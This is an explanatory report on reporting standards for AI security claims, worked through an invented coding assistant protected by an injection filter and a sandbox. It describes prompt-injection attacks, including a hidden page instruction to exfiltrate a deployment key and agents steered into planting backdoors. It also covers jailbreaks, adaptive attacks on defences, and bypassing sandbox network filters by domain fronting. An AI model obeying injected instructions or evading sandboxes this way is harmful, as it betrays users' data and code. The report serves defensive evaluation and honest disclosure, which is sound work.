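# Reporting standards for security claims about AI systems: stating what is not claimed, supporting independent reproduction, and guiding reviewers

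## What a security claim about an AI system is

A security claim about an AI system is a statement that a named system resists a named attack by a named kind of adversary under stated conditions. Developers make such claims when they release a model, a product built on a model, or a defence for either, and they usually offer test results as evidence. Buyers, regulators and other researchers then act on the claim, often without being able to repeat the tests. Reporting standards are conventions for presenting these claims so that readers can tell what the developer does and does not claim, what it tested, and how someone else could check the claim.

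The concern behind such standards, that others should be able to check what developers claim, predates current systems. In an early report on verifying developers' claims, OpenAI and its outside co-authors listed people who might need to check them: a user with a sensitive document to translate, a regulator tracing the cause of a self-driving car accident, an academic who lacks industry's computing power, and a developer wondering whether its competitors are cutting corners.

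### The worked example

This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer is about to release a coding assistant, which is a language model that works inside a programmer's project, edits files, runs commands and reads web pages when it needs documentation. Two defences protect the project from hostile pages. An injection filter scans each page and removes text that looks like an instruction to the model. A sandbox, an isolated environment with its own limits on files, network and commands, confines whatever the assistant runs.

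The developer tested one snapshot (a fixed, identifiable version of the model) in English, with default settings, on 1,000 web pages containing hidden instructions. It made the pages by writing 10 variants of each of 100 templates, and did not revise them during the test. It saw no unauthorised actions, meaning actions that a page demanded and the user had not asked for. In its draft announcement, the developer says that the assistant "prevents prompt injection".

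A test in which a system took no unauthorised action on 1,000 pages does not show that the system prevents prompt injection, because that claim covers every page, language, setting and later version. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with two hypothetical attack methods, one of which succeeds 65% of the time and the other 40%. Like the 1,000-page result, these rates describe only the particular prompts, settings and scoring in the test. Calling the first method superior generalises to attempts nobody made, and also requires a judgement about what "superior" ought to mean.

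Whether a statement is a measurement or a safety claim can depend on how a paper uses it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the machine-learning conference require reproducible evidence for claims that an advanced model is safe enough or adequately protected. The requirement would apply when a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses a claim to argue about whether to deploy a model, whether a risk threshold has been crossed, or whether a protection is adequate. "Refuses 94% of harmful prompts" would then be a safety claim in a paper that uses it this way and only a measurement in a paper that doesn't.

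### Attackers, attacks and success rates

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can do, what they want, and what the developer assumes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete one. It reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents (systems in which a model acts through tools) running on 13 models. In its threat model, the attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. They see the whole conversation so far, know which action to provoke, and can see which tools the agent has already used, though not the tools' full definitions. The agent then gets a single turn.

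Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks occur. But the bound only accounts for what an attacker knows, and a well-funded team with the same knowledge could do more than contestants did in three weeks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says more generally in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck will find.

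A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the system reads, which the system then follows against its user's interest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe the jailbreaker as a user working against the model's designer, and the injector as a third party working against the user. Injection is possible because language models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence on a fetched page can work as a command. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered as data runs as a database command.

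People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently, however. Willison (2024), who coined it, complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. NIST calls the hidden-instruction attack "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for an attack by the system's own user. Pillar Security, itself a vendor, reports in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two widely used references classify jailbreaking as prompt injection: the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks. It adds that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" on product pages without specifying which kind. A buyer who follows OWASP's grouping would think the draft announcement covers jailbreaks, which the developer of the coding assistant never tried.

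A safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop misuse of an AI system or attacks on it. Some definitions are narrower. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, defines misuse safeguards as measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. This excludes prompt-injection filters, because the attacker in a prompt injection is not the user. Developers now commonly stack safeguards so that if one fails, another may still stop the misuse or attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. A claim about stacked safeguards has to make clear whether it concerns one layer or the whole stack.

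The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed under a stated scoring rule, and the choice of what counts as an attempt can change it greatly. In the competition, participants made 271,588 distinct attempts and submitted for a verdict 67,634 times; 8,648 attacks succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, which gives an overall rate of about 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give about 12.8%.

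The scoring rule also affects the attack success rate. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply also met conditions such as giving no sign of the attack. That rule suits a study of concealment, but it would undercount successful attacks on the coding assistant, whose users would mind losing a password whether or not the reply revealed the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues add another choice, whether the rate describes single attempts or the attacker's best result from several.

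In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design or adjust the attack. Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences this way, argue that a defence evaluation without strong adaptive attackers is not convincing. The coding assistant's test had no such attacker, because nobody rewrote a template after seeing what the filter caught. A fixed set of attacks can still show that known attacks fail, but it gives little idea of what happens once an attacker has studied the filter.

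### Refusal, enforcement and skill

A security claim about an AI system may mean that the model declines a request, that the permissions around the model make the requested action impossible whatever the model attempts, or that the model is good at security work, such as finding vulnerabilities in code. Announcements conflate these meanings, and the first two are the easiest to confuse.

Suppose a programmer asks the assistant how a library handles dates, and the documentation page contains a hidden instruction to read the project's deployment key and post it to an outside address. The filter misses the instruction, but the model refuses to follow it and answers the question, so the tester records a pass. If the assistant's process can read the key file and the network is open, the key was protected only because the model happened to refuse that wording on that occasion, and it may follow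 a reworded instruction. If the sandbox blocks every connection to an unapproved address, the key does not reach the attacker's server even when the model follows the instruction.

SC Media, a security trade publication, describes the same gap, in which a model can correctly decline a tool call that the configuration would have allowed. It recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the forbidden request and confirming that the system still blocks the action. For the coding assistant, a tester could replace the model with a short script that issues the forbidden command, then check whether the sandbox blocks it.

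The 1,000 clean results cannot replace that test. If the filter removed every hidden instruction, or the model declined to follow any that got through, the sandbox never had to stop an attack. In either case, the developer would have seen the same results with the sandbox's rules switched off.

Enforcement is also limited, because the assistant has to edit the project and file permissions cannot separate wanted edits from planted ones. Dziemian and colleagues built their scenarios around this kind of harm, which is close to the agent's ordinary task. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug is steered into inserting a backdoor. NIST notes that current mitigations do not protect fully against every technique, and suggests that designers may assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material and limit the damage it can do. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting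 the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, likewise locate part of an agent's security outside the model, in its authorisation boundaries, stored memory, tools and human oversight.

Skill at security tasks is a capability, and a capable model can still be easy to hijack. In the competition Dziemian and colleagues report, capability and robustness were only weakly correlated. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they also rate as highly capable. They measured general capability, so the result applies to security skill only by analogy, and newer models have since replaced the 13 they tested. Still, the result does not support citing a model's high score on hacking exercises in a release as evidence that the product resists hackers.

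### Non-claims and their neighbours

A non-claim is an explicit statement of something the release does not prevent or that its tests did not establish. Several other kinds of statement look like non-claims but serve different purposes.

| Statement | How it might read for the coding assistant | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Non-claim about the defence | "The sandbox does not prevent a hidden instruction from changing code in the open project." | A known limit of the design |
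| Non-claim about the evidence | "We did not test pages in languages other than English." | A gap in knowledge; the defence may work there or fail |
| Assumption | "The user's own machine is free of malware." | A condition of the claim, which lapses if the condition is false |
| General disclaimer | "No system is perfectly secure." | Nothing about this system |
| Known bug | "The filter skips image captions; the next version will fix this." | A departure from intended behaviour, which the developer means to repair |
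| Out-of-scope entry in a bug-bounty policy | "We do not pay for reports of jailbreaks." | Which reports earn a reward |

The bug-bounty entry causes the most trouble. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, and a developer may exclude a class of report because it already knows of the problem, another company owns the component, or the reports would overwhelm its staff. A reader cannot tell from the exclusion whether the system resists the attack, so copying the list of exclusions into a release is no substitute for writing non-claims.

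"Does not prevent" describes the defence and stays true until the defence changes, while "was not validated" describes the evidence and can change with more testing. If the developer tests the defence on German pages and an attack gets through, the gap in the evidence becomes a known limit of the defence. If no attack gets through, the developer has some support for a wider claim.

A developer misleads readers if it writes "not validated" about a weakness it has already found, because that conceals the weakness. Writing "does not prevent" about something it never tested is also misleading, because it claims knowledge the developer lacks.

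Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and warn against mistaking the range of known threats for the range that anyone has tested. In the 22 attack studies they examined closely, the evidence is concentrated on single agents, with less on attacks that persist over time or spread between agents. They also say that these gaps describe their selection and may not hold for the whole field, which is a good example of stating what is not claimed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that outside assessors write a final report that identifies untested conditions and limits on access.

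### Where claims appear and who relies on them

The same claim often appears in several documents with different readers. A system card, which a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its tests and risks, reaches policymakers, researchers and companies that build on the model. A security white paper goes mainly to the staff who decide whether their organisation may buy the product. Programmers who install the software read the README, the project's introductory file, and people who look for vulnerabilities read the SECURITY file, which explains how to report them and often which versions receive fixes.

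Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that system cards for major models cite work published at NeurIPS, and that policy bodies use peer-reviewed research when they write their own rules. An overstated sentence in an abstract can therefore reach people who never read the paper.

The claim in an audit report comes from someone other than the developer, which is why boards, regulators and customers rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says such a report should state its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, and the reasoning and level of assurance behind its conclusions. Outsiders should get a standardised public summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

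No single binding standard covers all these documents. NIST describes its guidelines on attacks against AI systems as voluntary. Emerging legislation does build companies' safety frameworks into reporting requirements, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the frameworks of 12 AI companies. But each company wrote its own framework, so a duty to report against it does not create a shared format for stating what a defence resists. Vishwarupe and colleagues call reproducibility in this area "optional, fragmented, and unstandardised", and that description also fits the wording of the claims. No general standard would oblige the coding assistant's developer to say more than its draft announcement does.

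## Stating the claim and its scope

The slogan in the draft announcement, "prevents prompt injection", is hard to check because, however many attacks fail, another could still succeed and refute it. The developer needs to replace it with statements narrow enough for a test to confirm or refute, and to record which test supports each statement.

### Starting from a requirement

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers who evaluate misuse safeguards. In the first, before any testing, the developer writes down what the safeguards must achieve. AISI suggests deriving these requirements from a usage policy. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop them. This makes the claim testable, because a tester can try to show that a safeguard fails its requirement. The developer should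 also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes.

The coding assistant's attacker is not a user and never agreed to a usage policy, so the developer has to write the requirement from scratch. It might read: "An instruction hidden on a web page must not cause the assistant to run a command, change a file or open a connection that the user did not ask for." The attacker controls the page's text and nothing on the user's machine. The developer assumes the user has left the filter and the sandbox on.

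Next, the developer lists its safeguards. AISI distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards stop people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep attackers from reaching the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the defences effective over time. AISI leaves out protection against theft of the model. The filter and the sandbox are both system safeguards. Closing abusive accounts, a typical access safeguard, would do little here because the attacker only has to publish a web page. The draft announcement mentions no maintenance safeguard, such as a commitment to update the filter as attackers find new wordings.

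The developer then gathers evidence. AISI accepts red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards individually or in combination, as well as tests on existing datasets and automated attacks that use AI. It wants outsiders to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer gathered. The coding assistant's 1,000 fixed pages amount to a dataset test, which nobody outside the company has assessed.

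A fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were good enough at release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. AISI would like outside parties to criticise that justification, and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if needed.

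AISI also offers a template that turns these principles into a list of questions for developers. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes the template as "lightweight". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which AISI wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, is much more detailed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the example, a hypothetical developer follows AISI's principles and has a red team try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer then produces a curve for each red-team actor showing how much effort evasion takes.

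The developer then needs to know how much effort evasion must take for the safeguards to be adequate. In the example in AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer feeds the red team's results into a model that estimates how far the extra effort would dissuade real attackers, and compares the resulting risk with a level it set beforehand. This gives "adequate" a definite meaning, but it relies on a long chain of estimates, and AISI presents the approach as one of several.

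The five steps lead to a single justification for a whole set of safeguards. But an announcement contains separate claims, some much stronger than others, and the developer still has to decide what evidence each one needs.

### Measurements and judgements

Vishwarupe and colleagues call a claim descriptive if it only reports a measurement, and normative if it judges that the measurement is good enough for some purpose, such as releasing the model. The same number, such as the 94% refusal rate mentioned earlier, can support either kind of claim, depending on what the paper uses it to argue. Whether their proposal covers a claim also depends on how likely the claim is to inform governance, standards or procurement, whether or not its authors intended it to.

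Vishwarupe and colleagues treat any paper that reports an evaluation of certain dangerous capabilities as in scope, whatever its headline finding. These capabilities are autonomous cyber attacks, self-replication, strategic deception, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Otherwise, authors could try to keep a paper out of scope by testing for a dangerous capability and not claiming to have found it.

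Drawing a judgement from a measurement requires an extra premise about how much is enough. A 94% refusal rate may be enough for a model that could do little harm anyway, but it may be far too low where attackers can easily retry. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%.

A developer can make the premise visible by stating which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, asks for this. It also asks what would falsify the report's conclusions, and whether the developer registered those conditions before the test. Without that registration, a developer could set its pass mark after seeing the score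 and so always pass.

The rule of Vishwarupe and colleagues applies to abstracts and conclusions. A product announcement has neither, but its headline serves the same purpose. "Prevents prompt injection" is worded as a statement of fact, and a buyer will take it as a judgement that the protection is adequate.

### The claim inventory and the scope statement

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors attach a claim inventory, a list of every safety claim in the paper. Each entry gives the claim, its scope, the artefacts needed to evaluate it (such as code, prompts and logs), and how openly the authors will share them. It also includes any uncertainty from sources such as limited access or changes to the model between testing and deployment.

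The scope statement is the part of the entry that does most to make a claim checkable. It has four parts:

- The system that the authors evaluated. This could be a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from training, the checkpoint intended for launch, a version altered so that it refuses less, a stand-in for the deployed system, or the production configuration itself.
- The environment, which may be offline, live, or a protected copy that runs in parallel with the live system.
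- The pipeline components present in the test, including the method of drawing out the model's abilities, the scoring, any monitoring or processing of outputs, and any point at which a human steps in.
- The uncertainty that remains. Test inputs may differ from real ones, a model that judges the answers may make mistakes, and the model under test may behave differently because it recognises the test.

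Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat a security claim without a scope statement as limited in scope, however much material its authors share. That seems right, because a reader who has all the code and logs but doesn't know whether the test used the production configuration can't tell whether the result applies to the product.

The example inventory lists three claims about an invented model, which differ in how far outsiders can check them. One is that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 confidential prompts. Another gives its refusal rate on a public set of prompts before and after a kind of safety training, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The last is that incidents did not rise during 90 days of monitoring after deployment, which the entry labels as context that cannot justify a release. The refusal-rate entry mistakenly uses "reduces" for a change from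 71% to 94% after training, but readers can correct the verb because the numbers are beside it.

Their proposal has limits as a model for product announcements. It concerns conference papers on very capable general-purpose models, and it is still only a proposal. However, the inventory doesn't require a conference, and they estimate that a full one takes authors several hours.

### What other reporting schemes add

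McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist covers the test's relevance to a threat, how it was built and scored, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Several details that developers should report under the checklist would improve any security claim: the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during the test, the number of test items, an example item with the model's response, and the number of runs.

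Reports should describe any changes to a published test. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company turned a multiple-choice biology benchmark into open-ended questions. The change was meant to make the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can interpret the new score only if they know exactly what changed.

Outsiders can use the checklist to grade a report. *Comparing recent releases to the STREAM framework* (Tom Reed and two co-authors, 2025) compares it with the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A good grade would be little evidence that the evaluation itself was good, because STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. It is also limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity. Extending it to claims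 about a defence would require at least one new item, because the checklist has no question about what an attacker knew of the defence or whether the attacker revised the attack.

The US institute's guidance is broader in subject but also centres on capabilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. The draft offers voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. One practice is to report qualified claims, meaning claims stated with their limits. Princeton University researchers note in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that the draft focuses on capabilities but acknowledges that many of the practices also suit properties such as robustness.

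The Princeton researchers want claims to include more qualifications than the draft requires. Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they argue that a single run does not establish reliable performance, because the same agent often produces different outcomes on the same task. They also want developers to state whether a person supervises the system, since an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough only if someone checks its work. For the coding assistant, the developer would state whether the user approves each command.

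Other proposals use cards, short standard documents that accompany a model or an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues say the most widely adopted format is the model card, which gives a model's basic details and test results. They also point to Audit Cards, a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues for recording the context of an evaluation, such as the computing resources and data available to the evaluators and any independent review. That context matters to a security claim because a red team with two days and a small budget finds less than one with two months.

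In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The network is made up of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guide builds on the NIST draft and still links to the initial public version. The network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude, and record each change they make to the test procedure, with the reason and the effect.

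The network follows its own advice about stating exclusions. It excludes safeguard and red-team testing, even tests that could be automated, such as refusal tests. It also excludes evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results, although it says that many of its practices apply to agents too. The coding assistant is an agent under attack, so an evaluator would need other guidance on most of what makes the assistant difficult to test.

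*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends publishing how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how the model performs once they have, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. The last figure helps identify safeguards that look secure only because they block too much, such as a filter that stops every prompt injection by deleting every web page.

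| Fields required | Scheme | Does it cover security testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard requirements, attackers, assumptions, safeguards in use, evidence, reassessment plan | AISI's principles | Yes, for misuse by users; not for prompt injection or model theft |
| Each claim, with system, environment, components, uncertainty and artefacts | Claim inventory of Vishwarupe and colleagues | Yes, where a paper makes safety claims about a highly capable model |
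| Exact version, active mitigations, scoring, number of runs, falsification conditions | STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | No; chemical and biological capability benchmarks only |
| Objectives, test settings, statistical uncertainty, qualified claims | Draft AI 800-2, from NIST | In part; the focus is capability, but many practices carry over to robustness |
| Evaluators' resources and access, independent review | Audit Cards, as McCaslin and colleagues describe them | Not specifically; they record the context of an evaluation |
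| What the test measures, what it excludes, changes to the procedure | Guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No; safeguard and red-team testing are out of scope |
| Ease of bypass, harmless requests blocked, adequacy in each deployment configuration | *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* | Yes, for biological misuse only |

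None of these schemes fits a coding assistant that reads hostile web pages. The scope statement from Vishwarupe and colleagues comes closest. The assistant's developer can add to it the attackers and assumptions from AISI's scheme, the falsification conditions from STREAM, and the Princeton researchers' question about human supervision.

### An inventory for the coding assistant

When the developer tries to break its slogan into claims, it finds that it has no evidence about the sandbox, because the 1,000 pages may never have tested it. The developer therefore reruns the test, replacing the model with a script that tries to connect from inside the sandbox to 20 addresses not on the approved list. The sandbox blocks all 20 attempts. The developer can now write three entries.

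| | Claim 1: the whole product | Claim 2: the sandbox | Claim 3: the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The assistant took no unauthorised action on 1,000 web pages containing hidden instructions." | "The sandbox blocked all 20 connections that a script attempted to unapproved addresses." | "The defences are adequate for a preview in projects that hold no live passwords or keys." |
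| Kind | Descriptive | Descriptive | Normative |
| Version | Model snapshot 2.1, filter 1.4, sandbox 1.2 | Sandbox 1.2, without a model | As in claim 1 |
| Environment | Offline copies of the pages, in a test project | The same test project | Users' own projects |
| Components | Filter and sandbox on, default settings, no human approval of actions | Sandbox only | Filter and sandbox on; the user reviews each code change |
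| Uncertainty | English only; 100 fixed templates; unknown rate of scoring errors | Network connections only; other kinds of command may behave differently | Real attackers will adapt; nobody has measured how often users miss planted code |
| Evidence | Pages, logs and scoring rule | Script and log | Claims 1 and 2, and the developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk |

The release decision is much narrower than the slogan. If a project holds no live passwords or keys, an instruction that gets past the filter cannot be used to steal any from it. It can still be used to plant bad code, and the developer is relying on users to notice. A buyer who thinks this reliance is naive can say exactly which premise they reject. Following the STREAM items on falsification, the developer should also say what would make it withdraw the claim, such as a tester getting data out of the sandbox.

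The announcement could omit the table and say: "In our tests, version 2.1 with its default protections took no unauthorised action on 1,000 English-language pages built from 100 attack templates. We did not adapt the templates to our filter. We are releasing a preview for projects that contain no live credentials." It could link to the inventory for the remaining details.

### Common faults

Leaving out the version is probably the easiest mistake to make, because marketing staff think in product names. Suppose the developer retrains the model a month after the test and keeps calling it "the assistant". A reader of the announcement could not tell that the 1,000 results came from a model they can no longer use. The filter and the sandbox also need version numbers, because an update that makes the filter more lenient could make the product less secure even if the model stays the same.

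A version number may still not identify what the customer gets. The GovAI paper *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, because a developer may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. If the developer also sells the coding assistant as a service that runs on a customer's build server without the sandbox, claim 1 does not cover that service, even though the model snapshot is identical.

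Another fault is to cite a test with the safeguards off as evidence about a product that has them on. Whether they should be on depends on the claim. Testers have to leave a safeguard on to show that it works, but they should switch safeguards off to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because otherwise they may mistake a refusal for inability. McCaslin and colleagues relay an earlier criticism of developers who publish results only from safeguarded models, which then look less dangerous than they would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

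Suppose the coding assistant's developer tests the model with the filter and sandbox turned off, and it ignores the hidden instructions on 970 of the 1,000 pages. Advertising the product as 97% resistant would be wrong, and the figure could either understate or overstate the product's security. The filter might have caught most of the other 30 instructions. But the developer may let the finished product run commands without asking the user because it runs in a sandbox, and an instruction that gets through could then do more.

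The sample inventory from Vishwarupe and colleagues comes close to this fault. The title of their invented paper credits refusal training with bringing the model below the danger threshold. But according to the scope statement, the testers relaxed the model's refusals and disabled all its other safety measures. This test could support a claim that the model lacks the ability, but it cannot show what refusal training contributes. The scope statement at least lets a reader notice the mismatch.

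Developers also report the result of one component as if it described the whole system. There are good reasons to test components separately. AISI notes that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, and its example safety case combines the component results in a separate step. Developers make a mistake when they skip that step or simply multiply the results.

Suppose the filter misses 2% of hidden instructions, and the model, tested without the filter, follows 5% of them. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.1% success rate for attacks against the filter and model together. That is correct only if the model is no more likely to follow the instructions the filter misses than the rest. It may well be more likely to, because an instruction written to look like ordinary documentation could both get past the filter and be followed by the model. If the model follows half of the instructions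 the filter misses, the success rate is 1%, ten times the estimate.

These figures also do not cover hidden instructions that never pass through the filter. The filter scans web pages, but the assistant also opens files in the project, and an attacker could plant an instruction in the README of a software package the programmer has installed.

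## Stating what the system does not prevent

The coding assistant's developer knows about this gap from the design, but a user could easily assume that the filter checks everything the assistant reads. The developer can use a non-claim to tell the user that it does not. Software engineers wrote such statements long before AI agents existed, and most of their rules apply to agents too.

### Precedents in software security

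Internet engineers publish their protocols in documents called RFCs, each of which must include a section on security. Those sections had been weak, and *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) set rules for writing better ones. An author must describe which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", which attacks are in scope and still succeed, and which the protocol stops. Listing the in-scope attacks that succeed keeps an author from dismissing a known weakness as someone else's responsibility.

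The rules also restrict what an author can leave out. Even someone designing a protocol for a private office network must discuss its use across the internet with no firewall, even if only to justify excluding that use. If a protocol relies on another one for security, its author must specify what protection the other should provide and what the two achieve together. Rescorla and Korver also ask authors to describe the residual risk, which might come from a faulty implementation or a weakness in a related protocol.

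Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to decide which reported Windows vulnerabilities get a security update. It lists ten security boundaries, which separate code and data with different levels of trust, and gives each one a goal. The user boundary, for example, is meant to stop one user from reading or changing another's data without authorisation. Microsoft intends to fix a vulnerability that breaks a boundary if the damage is severe enough. Defence-in-depth features make attacks harder but may have limits built into their design, and Microsoft lists many for which it does not fix bypasses by default. One of these is User Account Control, the prompt that asks for permission before a program changes the system.

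Microsoft also names three things that people commonly mistake for boundaries, and says that nothing is a boundary unless the company has named it as one. It runs bug bounties on many defence-in-depth features whose flaws it doesn't promise to fix, so a bounty doesn't imply a promise of protection, just as a bounty exclusion isn't a statement that the company claims no protection.

The coding assistant's developer can use this distinction. The sandbox is a boundary, so a connection to an unapproved address would be a security bug. The filter is defence in depth, because the developer expects some hidden instructions to get past it. The model's refusals are also defence in depth. A buyer who knows this can base the decision on the sandbox and treat the filter and refusals as extra protection.

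The third precedent is the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which defines what the evaluation covers. The evaluation may cover only part of a product, but then nobody should present the result as an evaluation of the whole.

The security target also lists assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that users will not write down their passwords. Evaluators take these as true without testing them, so the vendor may not assume anything about how the product itself behaves. Under this rule, the coding assistant's developer could assume that the operating system works properly, but not that the model ignores hidden instructions, because that is part of what the developer is claiming.

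### Six kinds of non-claim

These precedents suggest six kinds of non-claim. The developer can exclude an adversary, an attack, a component or setting, or a property. It can also disclose a residual risk or a dependence on someone else's control. Current AI documentation has examples of each.

An excluded adversary is an attacker the developer does not try to stop. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the defences the company adopted for its Claude Opus 4 model under ASL-3, a tier of its safety policy. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. These are meant to stop attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems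 that process the weights.

For the state programmes and the ten or so groups, Anthropic's reason is that it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm they can do. This reason is useful because readers can dispute it. It is a prediction about test results and concerns what these groups would gain from a theft. It gives little indication of whether they would attempt one, or what would happen if they passed the weights on.

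Other ASL-3 defences are meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic aims to limit universal jailbreaks, which get past these safeguards consistently enough to extract long chains of information. It does not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks, or to stop someone from extracting a single commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. In the full report, Anthropic explains that the experts it consulted believe most of the risk comes from help with long processes that require repeated interactions.

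A developer can also exclude a component or setting from a security claim. Anthropic opens the documentation for the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, by explaining that the sandbox covers only shell commands, the text commands that run programs. The agent's file tools run outside it, as do hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and MCP servers (which connect the agent to other tools and data). Users have to turn the sandbox on. Even then, shell commands run unsandboxed on native Windows and, by default, when a required package is missing. Someone who knows only that Claude Code "has a sandbox" could wrongly assume that it covers all of these cases.

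An excluded property is a kind of protection that a defence does not offer, even when it works as intended. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the product's outside connections, so that an injected instruction has fewer ways to send a user's data to an attacker. OpenAI says that the setting does not prevent injections from appearing in the content ChatGPT processes, and that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer. Protection for the accuracy of answers is therefore an excluded property of the setting.

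Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* states that isolating the agent does not change what goes to the model, so the user's prompts and the files the agent reads still leave the machine. A digital signature on a model file has a similar limit. It shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but a dangerous model can still have a valid signature.

Some defences work only if users or administrators configure them carefully. The Claude Code sandbox filters network connections by domain and does not otherwise inspect the traffic. In an October 2025 version of the documentation, Anthropic made users responsible for allowing only trusted domains. It warned that allowing a broad domain such as github.com could let data out, and that an attacker might sometimes bypass the filter by domain fronting, which disguises a connection's real destination. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does not automatically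 disable every app in workspaces managed by an organisation, and OpenAI tells administrators to enable only the trusted apps that members need.

Residual risk is the risk that remains when the attack is in scope, the defence is on and everyone has met their responsibilities. Anthropic notes in *Sandbox environments* that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read, and that any setup in which the agent can write to the project can still modify its code. An agent with neither kind of access would be safer but of little use to a programmer.

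Some limits fit more than one kind. For example, a network filter's reliance on the user's list of domains is both a dependence and a source of residual risk, and it hardly matters which one the developer lists it under. The six kinds are most useful as a checklist for finding limits the developer has forgotten to mention.

### Writing a non-claim that people can use

A good statement of what a system does not prevent is specific. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, from a June 2026 version of the Claude Code documentation, says that sandboxed commands can by default read credential files, including those in the folder where programmers keep their login keys. "Some sensitive files may remain accessible" would also have been true, but readers would not have known which files were exposed.

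Examples of what a system does and does not cover also help. Anthropic listed uses that each classifier category covers when it described the classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model, and it included some cybersecurity uses that fall outside the categories. A reader with an unusual case can then compare it with the nearest example.

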